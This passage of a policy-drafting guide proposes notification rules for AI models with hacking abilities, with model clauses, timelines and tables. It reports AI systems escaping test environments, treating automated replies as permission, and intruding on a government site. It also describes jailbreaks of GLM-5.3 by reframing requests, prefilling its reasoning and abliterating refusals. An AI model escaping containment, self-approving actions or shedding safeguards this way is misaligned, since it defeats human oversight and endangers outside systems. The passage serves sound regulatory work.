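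This rule addresses the different causes of the 2026 incidents. A check before the first run could have found the open connections at Anthropic's contractor and Irregular, and the ban on internet access would have applied to the connection AISI opened deliberately. An escape such as OpenAI's is harder to prevent, so the clause also requires monitoring. But monitoring has limits too, since OpenAI's system checks actions separately from the agent's work and a harmful action can happen before anyone intervenes.

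Under the clause, a model's request for permission cannot replace a barrier. In the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra sent at least one request for permission in 82 per cent of runs and treated a generic automated reply as approval in 44 per cent. If a test requires approval for an action, a person has to read the request.

The main objection to isolation is that it makes tests less realistic and could hide an ability that depends on looking things up. Testers can reduce the problem by placing copies of common tools and documentation inside the environment. Offline tests can also reveal a lot. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, and both Astra models solved it. Small developers may not be able to afford a secure environment, so the authority should offer them one.

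### How quickly a test goes out of date

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier-generation OpenAI model released to the public only in July, never solved it.

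Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. A saturated test can no longer rank those models, but it can still support a notification duty, because a model that passes has the ability the test measures. Saturation is a bigger problem in a law with several tiers, where the authority needs to know which models belong in the highest one.

Models' cyber capabilities are also advancing faster. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months and found that the most recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

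The difference matters for legislation that takes 18 months to pass and come into force. Models that can complete two-hour tasks when drafting begins would be able to complete tasks of about 9.5 hours by the time the law applies if task length doubles every eight months, or about 28 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, since AISI also found that the measured rate of progress changes when the limit on computing effort is raised.

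### Four ways to keep the threshold current

| Method | How it adapts | Main failure | Cost to legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Only when the legislature amends the law | It eventually covers nearly every new model | Low |
| Scheduled review | At set dates | Models change greatly between reviews | Low between reviews, higher as one approaches |
| Delegation to an agency | Whenever the agency acts | The agency moves too slowly, or changes the rules without warning | Moderate if rules are public, high if they are secret |
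| Threshold relative to available models | Automatically | Dangerous models drop out as others catch up | High |

A fixed capability threshold produces more and more notices as models improve, which is tolerable only while the duty stays light.

Reviews at fixed dates give companies time to prepare. But if the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow almost sixfold between annual reviews, compared with about 2.4-fold between reviews every six months. The law also has to provide for a missed review, most simply by keeping the old threshold in force.

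An agency can act faster than a legislature, although the Commerce Department never completed its reporting rule under Executive Order 14110. Delegating to an agency can also leave developers unsure what is required of them. When the White House finished its classified framework in August, The Next Web reported that an official would not say which metrics would apply, how the government would disclose results or when any of it would take effect.

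Relative thresholds adjust automatically, but, as with Amazon's baseline, a competitor's release can remove the duty to notify. A developer therefore can't be sure of its duties until it knows what its competitors are about to release. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, so an ability could leave the category in about half a year and still be just as useful to an attacker.

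Anterola and colleagues propose a different kind of relative threshold for AI that automates AI research. Evaluators would measure progress, establish its usual rate and check whether a new model breaks the trend. They don't propose this for hacking, and it would work badly there as a trigger for notice because it might cover a sudden jump such as Mythos Preview but miss an equally dangerous model that followed the trend. It would be more useful as a signal for the authority to review its tests early.

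A drafter can combine the certainty of a fixed threshold with an agency's speed by separating the ability from the test:

> *Updating clause.* Only an amendment to this Act may change the ability that defines a covered model. The authority must review the tests in the annex every six months, and within 30 days if a model breaks the established trend. It must publish any change 60 days before the change takes effect. A developer that registered a test before that date may complete it under the old rules within 30 days of registration. The authority may suspend a faulty test at once if it names a replacement.

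Suppose the authority publishes a harder range on March 1, 2027, to take effect on April 30. A company that registers its test on April 20 can use the old range until May 20, while a competitor that registers on May 3 has to use the new one. For about three weeks, two equally capable models could get different results. The first company would be more likely to have to give notice because its range is easier, and it could avoid this by waiting ten days to register. The authority should therefore keep treating success on the old range as sufficient ground for notice whenever the new range is harder but tests the same ability.

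## Write the notification duty: who tells whom, when and what

A developer whose model meets the test needs to know who must file the notice, how soon, with which authority, what to put in it, and whether to wait before release. American drafters have no federal AI statute to copy. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey from late November, describes several bipartisan proposals, some of which include evaluations before deployment, but none had become law. Drafters can borrow wording for some of these choices from older notification rules for mergers, chemicals and encryption.

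### Mergers, chemicals and encryption

Under the premerger rules in the U.S. Code, both companies in a large deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days before closing. The agencies can end the wait early. If the agencies request more information during the 30 days, they can extend the wait until 30 days after receiving it, and only a court can extend it further. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may close the deal, but the government can still sue later.

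The maker of a new chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before manufacture. Under the older text in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011), a company that had given notice could generally go ahead when the notice period ended, unless the agency acted. Amendment notes on the website CustomsMobile date the removal of that wording to 2016. The current U.S. Code keeps the 90-day notice but turns the notification duty into preclearance, because the agency must review the notice and make a finding about the chemical's risk before manufacture can begin. If the agency misses its deadline, it refunds the company's fee but still has to make the finding.

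Under the export rules for encryption, an exporter of some products files a classification request with the Commerce Department and can generally start exporting under a licence exception 30 days later, unless the department intervenes.

| Feature | Source | Does it suit AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| The company may go ahead if the authority does nothing | Premerger, encryption | Yes; this keeps the duty from becoming preclearance |
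| An incomplete filing starts the clock if the company explains what is missing | Premerger | Yes, if the authority can quickly reject an empty form |
| The duty covers information that is "reasonably ascertainable" | Chemicals | Yes, as a backstop |
| A "significant new use" requires a new notice | Chemicals | Partly; the agency must first define the use by rule, which is too slow for monthly upgrades |
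| The threshold changes once a year | Premerger | No; models improve too fast |
| One filing covers one event | Premerger | No; a model keeps changing after release |

The yearly adjustment works for mergers because it follows the size of the economy. The National Law Review's *FTC Announces New HSR Notification Thresholds for 2026* (2026) reports that the minimum deal size rose about 6 per cent, from $126.4 million to $133.9 million. AI models' hacking ability changes far more than that in a year.

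### The company that must file

The developer that controls a model's training should file the notice, because it has the weights and usually sees the test results first. A named officer should sign it, so that the company can't later blame a misleading answer on a junior engineer.

An authority also needs to know which companies to watch. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that regulators can demand information only from companies they know the law covers, but may need that information to identify those companies. New York's RAISE Act partly solves this by requiring large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. The register identifies the companies but not the models they use internally.

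Premerger law requires both sides of a deal to file, so one company's notice can reveal the other's failure to file. When a developer uses a model internally, there is no second party to file, but outside evaluators could fill part of this gap. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department regularly review each developer and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours.

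### Which event should start the duty?

A law could start the duty to notify at any of five points. The earliest is a forecast before training, and the latest is public release. The cases of 2026 show how much the choice matters.

| Starting event | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Unreleased OpenAI models in the July breach of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before training | Notice of a large model, probably without mention of hacking | Same | Same |
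| First result over the threshold, or doubt about it | Possibly by February 24 | August 7 at the latest | Before the breach, if an earlier test had shown the ability |
| Internal use | February 24 | Before August 7 | Only if evaluation counts as use |
| Release to partners | Several weeks before April 7 | Early September | No notice |
| Public release | No notice | Early September | No notice |

The February date comes from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), which reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for six weeks before the announcement. The paper also cites a 24-hour review that Anthropic held before internal use, so the company may have had some evidence of the model's abilities by then.

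A forecast gives the longest warning, but it may miss an ability the developer isn't aiming for, such as Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits. It is still a good enough basis for a short registration form with the company's name, a contact and the date of the first planned test.

Internal use would be a better trigger if lawyers could agree on when it begins. California and New York require large developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper observe that neither law defines "extensively". A model can move from experiments to daily work without a clear moment of deployment. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill, defines deployment as access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying noncompliant models doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company.

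Kwon and Casper describe two ways to draw the line. A functional test depends on whether the company relies on the model's work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with fewer safeguards. It fits the risk well, but the authority has to trust the company's answers. A mechanical test, such as a limit on the total computation used to run the model, is easier to verify but can cover harmless use and miss dangerous use. A simpler mechanical line is the first use by anyone outside the team that trains and tests the model, which an inspector can check in the access logs.

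Even this line would not have covered the July breach, because the models were still under evaluation. But if the law counted evaluation as use, a developer would have to give notice before it had any results to report. The test result is therefore the best main trigger, and the developer must have tested the model by the time internal use begins. An earlier notice would at least have let the authority ask OpenAI about the test environment before the next run.

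*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) combines several triggers in a similar way. In the hypothetical government-run project it describes, technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reporting an ability well before it becomes unacceptable, which supports starting the duty to notify at a single completed run on the range.

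### The incentive not to test

If the duty to notify depends on what a developer knows, developers have a financial reason not to test their models. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its new model would pass the hacking test. If the model passes, the company must wait 30 days before release, which would cost it $20 million. Testing therefore has an expected cost of $6 million, plus the cost of the test. If the company doesn't test, it has no result to report and avoids both costs.

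The most direct remedy is to require tests at fixed points. An authority can easily check whether a company tested a model before internal use or before release. It is harder to choose test dates while the model is improving. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that company policies in 2025 scheduled evaluations by growth in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as the amount of computation. OpenAI's policy called for an evaluation at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew eightfold, OpenAI would have to run three evaluations and the other two companies one each.

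A "should have known" standard covers developers that ignore obvious signs. A company whose partners had reported working exploits couldn't defend itself by saying it had never run the official test. The chemicals statute similarly requires a notice to include certain information "known" to the company or "reasonably ascertainable". But a court might take years to decide what a developer should have known, and a careful start-up can't be sure in advance how much checking is enough.

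A presumption based on compute gives companies a reason to test, because the law treats every model trained with more than a set amount of compute as covered until tests rule it out. This is close to how the EU treats general ability. But companies then also have a reason to test badly, which is why the 59-run rule and the conditions in the technical annex matter. De Mooy adds that developers can keep training compute just below the threshold and then improve the model with methods that need little compute, so the presumption would miss some dangerous models.

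Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to ignore dangerous capabilities, but they depend on the developer for access and often for payment. A law that relies on them should guarantee their access and let them report directly to the authority.

These remedies work better together, and the penalty for a missed test can be very simple:

> *Testing-date clause:* A developer must run the annex tests before anyone outside the model's training and testing team uses the model, before each wider release, and at least every three months. If the developer misses a test, the model counts as covered from the date the test was due. A developer also counts as knowing what it could have learned with reasonable effort.

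The company in the example now gains nothing by avoiding the test, since an untested model has to wait 30 days anyway. Testing gives it a 70 per cent chance of avoiding the wait, worth an expected $14 million. The clause therefore gives the company a reason to test where it previously had a reason not to, and nobody has to prove what the company suspected.

The notification duty still needs a penalty for companies that skip both the test and the notice. The premerger penalty of up to $53,088 a day would total at most about $1.6 million over 30 days, so this company would save money by paying it. Kwon and Casper suggest scaling penalties to revenue. They also consider whistleblower protection essential because employees may be the only people who know about a violation.

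### The filing deadline

The notice should be due soon after the trigger, even if the developer can't yet answer every question. If OpenAI had been given 14 days to file after its August 7 announcement, the notice could have arrived as late as August 21, which was 13 days before Astra's release. With a three-day deadline, the authority would have had it by August 10.

Three days is enough to report which model showed which ability, but not to finish a full set of tests. The premerger rules accept an incomplete filing if it explains what is missing. An AI law could do the same and set a later date for the rest. The authority would need a few days to reject a form that left out the essentials, because otherwise a company could start the clock by filing a blank form.

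### What the notice should contain

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups the useful information under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For a notice about hacking, capabilities come first, but the other groups matter too. A model used by five testers in an isolated room is less urgent than the same model used by 3,000 employees with access to production systems.

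Delaney and colleagues propose standards for reports on internal use that would also make a notice more honest. A company should present the strongest arguments against its own safety conclusions, state how uncertain it is and explain why it left out any expected evidence. Without that explanation, the authority can't tell whether a test is missing because it was irrelevant or because the company preferred not to run it.

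The statute itself should list the notice's core contents, because a court can strike down details that an agency fills in. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a longer premerger form, which it estimated would triple the time and expense of preparation. A federal court struck the form down a year later. According to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates FTC's New HSR Rules* (2026), the court held that the FTC had not shown that the extra information was "necessary and appropriate", as the statute required. Mondaq's *What's Old Is New Again* (2026) adds that the agency couldn't name one past harmful merger that the new questions would have exposed during the initial waiting period.

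An AI authority would have even less history to rely on. If its statute let it ask only for "necessary" information, a developer could challenge every question on the first form. Listing the required information in the statute avoids most of that risk, but the list would be harder to change. The authority could still ask follow-up questions. To handle complaints that a request is too burdensome, it could follow premerger law, which requires each agency to name a senior official who isn't responsible for the case to hear them.

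### Which authority should receive it?

The National Security Agency has secure facilities and people who understand exploits, and it already runs the test under Executive Order 14409. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that foreign developers may face objections at home if they submit models to an American signals intelligence agency. An American developer might also wonder whether the agency wants to fix the flaws that the developer's model finds or use them.

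A civilian authority would be easier to trust, but it would need enough money and security-cleared staff to understand the notices it receives. America's civilian testing centre has only a small budget. A reasonable compromise is for developers to file with a civilian authority, which passes the notice to named security agencies within a day. The law can limit what those agencies may do with the notice.

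Developers should also be able to file once. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that a reworked version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would override only less strict state laws, so companies could owe separate notices to several states. Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement for mergers in Washington and Colorado, where companies send the state attorney general a copy of the federal form. For AI, each additional copy would increase the risk of a leak, so states might receive only a short version.

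### Thirty days or ninety?

A waiting period gives defenders time to act on a notice, but it also delays a product that may be useful to them.

| Measure | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest public release of Astra, with notice on August 7 | September 6, three days later than the actual release | November 5, about two months later |
| Time for a fix that takes two weeks, the average for serious flaws in Project Glasswing | Enough if defenders find the flaw in the first half | Enough for most flaws |
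| Share of the usual 90-day disclosure period | One third | All of it |
| Growth in the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete, at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time | About 16% | About 55% |

A 90-day wait suits a chemical, which stays the same during the wait, but AI developers can release successive models less than 90 days apart. OpenAI launched Astra only 56 days after the broad release of GPT-5.6, so a 90-day wait would have required it to notify the government about Astra before that release. Delaney and colleagues note that GPT-4 spent about six months in internal use, while outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks before release. A 90-day wait would have fitted easily into GPT-4's schedule but could have delayed GPT-5 considerably.

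The case for 90 days is that defenders can't start work on the day a company files. If they get access after ten days, a 30-day wait leaves them 20 days to find flaws, write fixes and persuade people to install them. Hospitals and small utilities may need longer just to schedule the downtime. But a longer wait wouldn't shorten the patch gap that follows each fix, or stop other companies from releasing similar models in the meantime.

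For a duty meant to stay light, 30 days before public release is the better default, provided that defenders get access early. The wait shouldn't apply to them. The 30 days of government access under Executive Order 14409 come before release to partners, so a review that used the full period could postpone the repairs it was supposed to encourage. A notification law could start both periods at once:

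> *Notice clause.* A developer must file a notice within three days after the duty begins. If information is missing, the developer must explain why and supply it within 21 days. Within five working days, the authority may reject a notice that does not identify the model and the ability. The developer may give the authority and vetted defenders access to the model as soon as it has filed the notice. It may release the model to the public 30 days after filing, whether or not the authority has replied.

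The last sentence keeps the notification duty from becoming preclearance. It also avoids a weakness of premerger law, which lets agencies extend the 30-day wait by asking for more information. If they ask on day 29 and the company takes 60 days to respond, the wait can last until day 119.

### Keeping the notice from helping attackers

An authority's files would list the country's most dangerous models, so foreign intelligence services would want to steal those files. The best protection is to leave out of the notice whatever the authority doesn't need. It should not contain model weights, their storage location or working exploits. Developers should report each flaw to the software's maker and tell the authority only how many they have found and reported. If officials need to see test transcripts, they can read them at the developer's premises.

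An exploit left out of the file can't be subpoenaed from it, but secrecy rules protect the rest of the file less reliably. Premerger filings are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but they can become public in legal proceedings and may go to Congress. Ropes & Gray raises a similar concern that lawyers might later subpoena the information companies share with the federal clearinghouse for software flaws.

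Details of a company's internal security need extra protection. Delaney and colleagues recommend describing measures against insiders in a separate confidential annex, since a dishonest employee could use a list of access controls and monitoring systems to get around them. They also advise companies to consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read the report. The authority should therefore keep notices out of any database that AI agents can search.

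The chemicals agency must publish a short description of each notice within five working days, usually identifying the substance only by its general class. The AI authority should not do the same, because so few companies train leading models that even a vague description could reveal which one had a new model worth attacking. It should wait until a model's public release to publish a description, and publish only yearly totals for models that stay private.

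Companies will also write more frankly if they know how the authority may use their answers. After OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health website, a review recommended considering mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines and protections that would encourage companies to report incidents and near misses. The Australian government accepted the recommendations in November. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government's plan for new legislation didn't address limits on how information from incident reports could be used. A notification law could let the authority use a notice to protect systems and enforce the notification duty, but not pass it to other regulators for unrelated cases. The law shouldn't give immunity, because a company could then protect itself from liability by admitting wrongdoing in a notice.

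### When a model changes

A notice can be out of date within weeks. Kwon and Casper warn that companies usually decide for themselves whether a change is "material", and that many small changes can add up to a large one without any of them counting as material. Suppose a law requires a company to update its notice when a model's score on a set of hacking puzzles rises by ten percentage points. A company releases four versions, each four points better than the last. It never has to update its notice if it compares each version with the one before, but if it compares each with the version in its last notice, it has to report the third, which is 12 points better.

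The law should also cover changes that don't affect the score. Delaney and colleagues count a version with fewer safeguards as a new risk, but not a bug fix or the addition of one tool. They recommend updating the safety argument within 14 days after a change undermines it, with quarterly reports as a backstop. A stolen model or a successful bypass of safeguards is too urgent for a 14-day deadline.

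> *Update clause.* A developer must update its notice within three days if (a) a new version shows a listed ability for the first time or scores ten points higher than the version in the last notice, (b) the developer widens access or weakens safeguards beyond what the notice described, or (c) the developer learns of a theft, a bypass or unauthorised action by the model. It must also confirm or correct the notice every three months. A new 30-day wait applies only to a version that shows a listed ability for the first time.

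The last sentence lets developers ship routine improvements without delay. It could also let them greatly improve an ability the model already had, so the authority should track the size of the gains as well as the number of updates.

### A worked timeline

Suppose a company has trained a model called Tern. The law lists two abilities: building a working exploit for a known flaw, and completing an intrusion on a cyber range. The company has already registered with the authority.

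| Date in 2027 | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2 | Before internal use, Tern builds a working exploit in the official test | The duty begins |
| Friday, March 5 | The company files, explaining that it has not finished the range test | The 30-day wait begins |
| Monday, March 8 | Two hundred employees start using Tern | No further notice, because the filing described this use |
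| Monday, March 15 | Twenty software makers get access and start looking for flaws | No wait for defenders |
| Friday, March 26 | The company submits the missing results: Tern failed all 59 range runs | The notice is complete |
| Monday, April 5 | The wait ends; day 30 was a Sunday, so it runs to the next working day | The authority has not replied |
| Tuesday, April 6 | The company releases Tern to the public with safeguards | Publication of a short notice |
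| Tuesday, May 11 | A researcher shows the company a way around the safeguards | Update due by Friday, May 14 |
| Monday, June 7 | The company confirms the rest of the notice | Three-month check |
| Monday, June 14 | An upgraded version completes the range for the first time | A new duty begins |
| Thursday, June 17 | The company files an updated notice | A new wait begins for the upgrade only |
| Tuesday, July 20 | The company releases the upgrade | The wait ended on Monday, July 19 |

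The software makers had Tern for three weeks before the public did. Repairs took two weeks on average, so they could probably fix the flaws they found in the first week, but many found later would still be unfixed on April 6. The company could keep selling the earlier version during the second wait, which therefore cost it less than the first.

If the company had skipped the March test, Tern would have counted as covered when the employees started using it on March 8. The company would have had to file by March 11 and wait until April 12, a week longer than it did by testing on time.

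The March 5 notice could fit on one page:

| Item | Entry for Tern |
|---|---|
| Company and contact | Legal name, responsible officer and a telephone number that someone answers at all hours |
| Model | Name, version number and date of the tested version |
| Reason for notice | Built a working exploit for a known flaw on March 2 |
| Test conditions | Safeguards off; harness, token budget, number of runs and every result, including forbidden shortcuts |
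| Missing evidence | Range test unfinished; results due by March 26 |
| Doubts | Strongest reasons to think the test overstated or understated the ability |
| Current use | Eight testers in an isolated environment |
| Planned use | 200 employees from March 8, 20 software makers from March 15, the public from April 6 |
| Safeguards | What each group can and cannot get from the model, with known bypasses |
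| Flaws found | Number found and number reported to their makers, without technical details |
| Incidents | Any action against an outside system during testing |
| Next test | Planned date and expected changes to the model |
| Sealed annex | Protection of the weights, number of people with access and measures against insiders |
| Signature | The officer confirms that the notice includes everything the company knows or could reasonably find out |

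For the June upgrade, the company would need to change only the version, the reason for the notice, the test results and the release dates, and it would confirm the other entries.

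## Cover open-weight, foreign and modified models

When a researcher found a way around Tern's safeguards on May 11, the company could fix the problem because it ran Tern on its own servers. If the company had published the weights on April 6, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept using the unprotected version. According to AISI, a developer that releases a model openly permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on every copy and withdraw the model. Notice before an open release therefore comes at the developer's last chance to withhold the weights.

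### How easily the safeguards come off

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because it judged the model to be so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It used the time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic later tested how well those controls worked. GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious request, but complied 64 per cent of the time when the testers described the same work as an authorised exercise. That rose to 92 per cent when they also wrote the opening of its private reasoning. After they edited the weights to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration, the model complied in every case they tried, and its general scientific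 ability stayed about the same. Other developers had published their own edited versions within days of the launch.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But the US testing centre, CAISI (2026), reached a similar conclusion in its full report on the earlier GLM-5.2.

A developer's description of what its model refuses to do is therefore of little use in a notice about an open release. It would be more useful for the developer to fine-tune a copy for hacking and test it before release, since others will probably fine-tune the model for hacking afterwards. This costs more than the ordinary test and produces a dangerous model that the developer then has to guard or delete.

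### How far open models trail

In July, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, then ran them on cyber ranges, including one called The Last Ones. CAISI has made its own estimates using different benchmarks.

| Open model and test | Closest closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
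| GLM-5.2, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probably over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, CAISI's cyber tests | Leading US models | 4 months |

AISI estimates the open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the range suggests a lag of more than seven months, because it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading hacking model even when it was released. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

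In July AISI cautioned that its results didn't predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. In August GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one benchmark, ExploitBench. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Open models still trail the best closed ones on longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

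Open-weight models may not lag behind closed ones in some kinds of work. In November the Israeli company A Security put seven models into the same four-agent system and had them attack purpose-built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the planted flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports. This was one vendor's test with three runs per model, and it covered only flaws in web applications. Still, a drafter shouldn't assume that every dangerous ability appears in a closed model first.

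### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available as a hosted service on July 16 and promised to release the weights by July 27. Government testers at UK AISI and the American CAISI tested the model in the interval and published their joint assessment on July 23, four days before the deadline.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2. It completed the whole test once, and the testers concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

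The testers called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error. The American models ran without their system-level safeguards, so an ordinary user would have found it harder to get the same help from them.

The assessment shows that a government can learn something useful about a foreign model in a week if the developer offers hosted access before releasing the weights. Z.ai, by contrast, released GLM-5.2 with open weights on June 16, and CAISI completed its assessment of that model 22 days later, on July 8.

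Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights as promised, under a licence that places commercial obligations on some companies that sell access to the model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Criminals can ignore the licence, though it may influence cloud companies. The model's size is more of an obstacle to misuse. Woodward and Rogoyski put it at 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. An attacker would need to rent or steal powerful hardware to run it, at least until someone makes a smaller version.

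### The time that notice of a closed model buys

Notice of a closed model also gives defenders early warning of open models to come. If a developer gives notice 30 days before release and open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, defenders have roughly five to eight months before anyone can download a comparable model.

Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 provide a rough check. GLM-5.3's weights were due around August 28, 185 days after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally and 143 days after the public announcement. Notice on the first day of internal use would therefore have added six weeks of warning. The rest of the time came from the lag between the two models, which no notification law controls.

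Defenders may not manage to use that time well. Open-source maintainers would need almost ten months to patch the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them at the pace of Project Glasswing's first six weeks, though that pace probably understates their progress. Most organisations also had no access to Mythos Preview, so the early warning would have given them a chance to install updates and replace old equipment rather than search for new flaws.

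The calculation works only for abilities that closed models reach first. If an open model is the first to show an ability, defenders have only the time between the developer's notice and the model's release. Anterola and colleagues also assume that open weights expose more people to harm than a public service does. Both points support a longer wait for open releases than the 30 days that suit a hosted model. At the Glasswing pace, maintainers could patch about 107 of those 530 serious flaws in sixty days, twice as many as in thirty but still only a fifth of the total. The longer wait would burden people who rely on open models because they are cheap, private and adaptable, and a developer abroad might ignore it.

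### Developers abroad

The EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, so a Chinese company that offers a free download to European users has the same duty to notify as a French company that sells access. If its model is in the systemic-risk class, the Chinese company must also appoint a representative in the EU. The representative gives the Commission a point of contact, but the Commission may still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets. The Act applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist's upload may fall outside it.

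American export law controls what leaves the country and what foreigners inside it may receive, so it gives the United States no power to demand notice from Moonshot about a model that Americans download. Its effects can still be broad. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June Anthropic disabled its two restricted models for everyone, including businesses and governments in allied countries, because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

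The text of the framework under Executive Order 14409 is unpublished, so it is unclear to outsiders whether it leaves Chinese models out. The Next Web describes it as a test for America's most advanced models. The press also reports that it covers only closed-source models, which would exclude open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 regardless of where their developers are based. American officials at CAISI have assessed Chinese open models, but they don't need the framework to test a model that anyone can use.

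A notification law could combine the European approach with a duty on domestic companies:

> *Reach clause.* This Act applies to any developer, wherever based, that makes a covered model available to people in this country by download, hosted access or sale. If the developer has not given notice, the first company that sells access to the model in this country must give notice within three days, using the information it has or can reasonably obtain. If the model's weights are already public, the company need not wait before offering the model.

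The reason for the last sentence is that attackers would already have the weights, so making the company wait would mainly inconvenience its customers. The company could run the official tests but would know little about the model's training. Companies might also delay offering a model until a competitor had filed. Nobody would have to file for a foreign model that people only downloaded and ran themselves, so the authority would still need to test major open releases on its own initiative.

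A legislature could instead ban foreign models whose developers refuse to file, but an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that a ban could deprive defenders of useful tools. During the July breach, Hugging Face tried an American frontier model for its defence and then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. A ban on Chinese models would have taken that tool away, even though the models used in the breach were American. The article accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors, but a government can address that danger with rules for sensitive systems rather than a general ban.

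### When someone else changes the model

A model released below the threshold can cross it later if someone other than its developer trains it further, gives it a better harness or combines it with another model.

Further training can greatly increase a model's offensive capability. Z.ai reports on its model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploitation scores with the same base model, and that all the gains came from later training. Z.ai did this training itself, but anyone with the GLM-5.2 weights, enough computing power and the right training data could have tried something similar.

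The harness around a model also affects how well it performs. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test of finding one common web flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records by changing a reference. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent, and a purpose-built system from the security company Semgrep scored 53 to 61 per cent. The two entries differed in more than their harnesses, so the gap can't be attributed to the harness alone.

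A law that assigns each model to one developer is hardest to apply when users combine models from different developers. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) tested models on ten penetration-testing scenarios. On its own, DeepSeek v4 Pro was weaker than GLM 5.1, but it approached the problems differently, and using the two together increased what open models could do. Neither company built that combination or could have tested it before release.

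A drafter has three main ways to assign the duty.

| Rule | What it covers well | What it misses | Who bears the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on the modifier | Fine-tuned models, harnesses and combinations that add an ability | Anonymous modifiers and people who never test | Whoever made the change |
| Share of compute | Large retraining projects | Cheap fine-tuning, harnesses and combinations | A few companies with large budgets |
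| Retest after a material change | Upgrades by a known developer | Changes the developer doesn't know about | Mostly the original developer |

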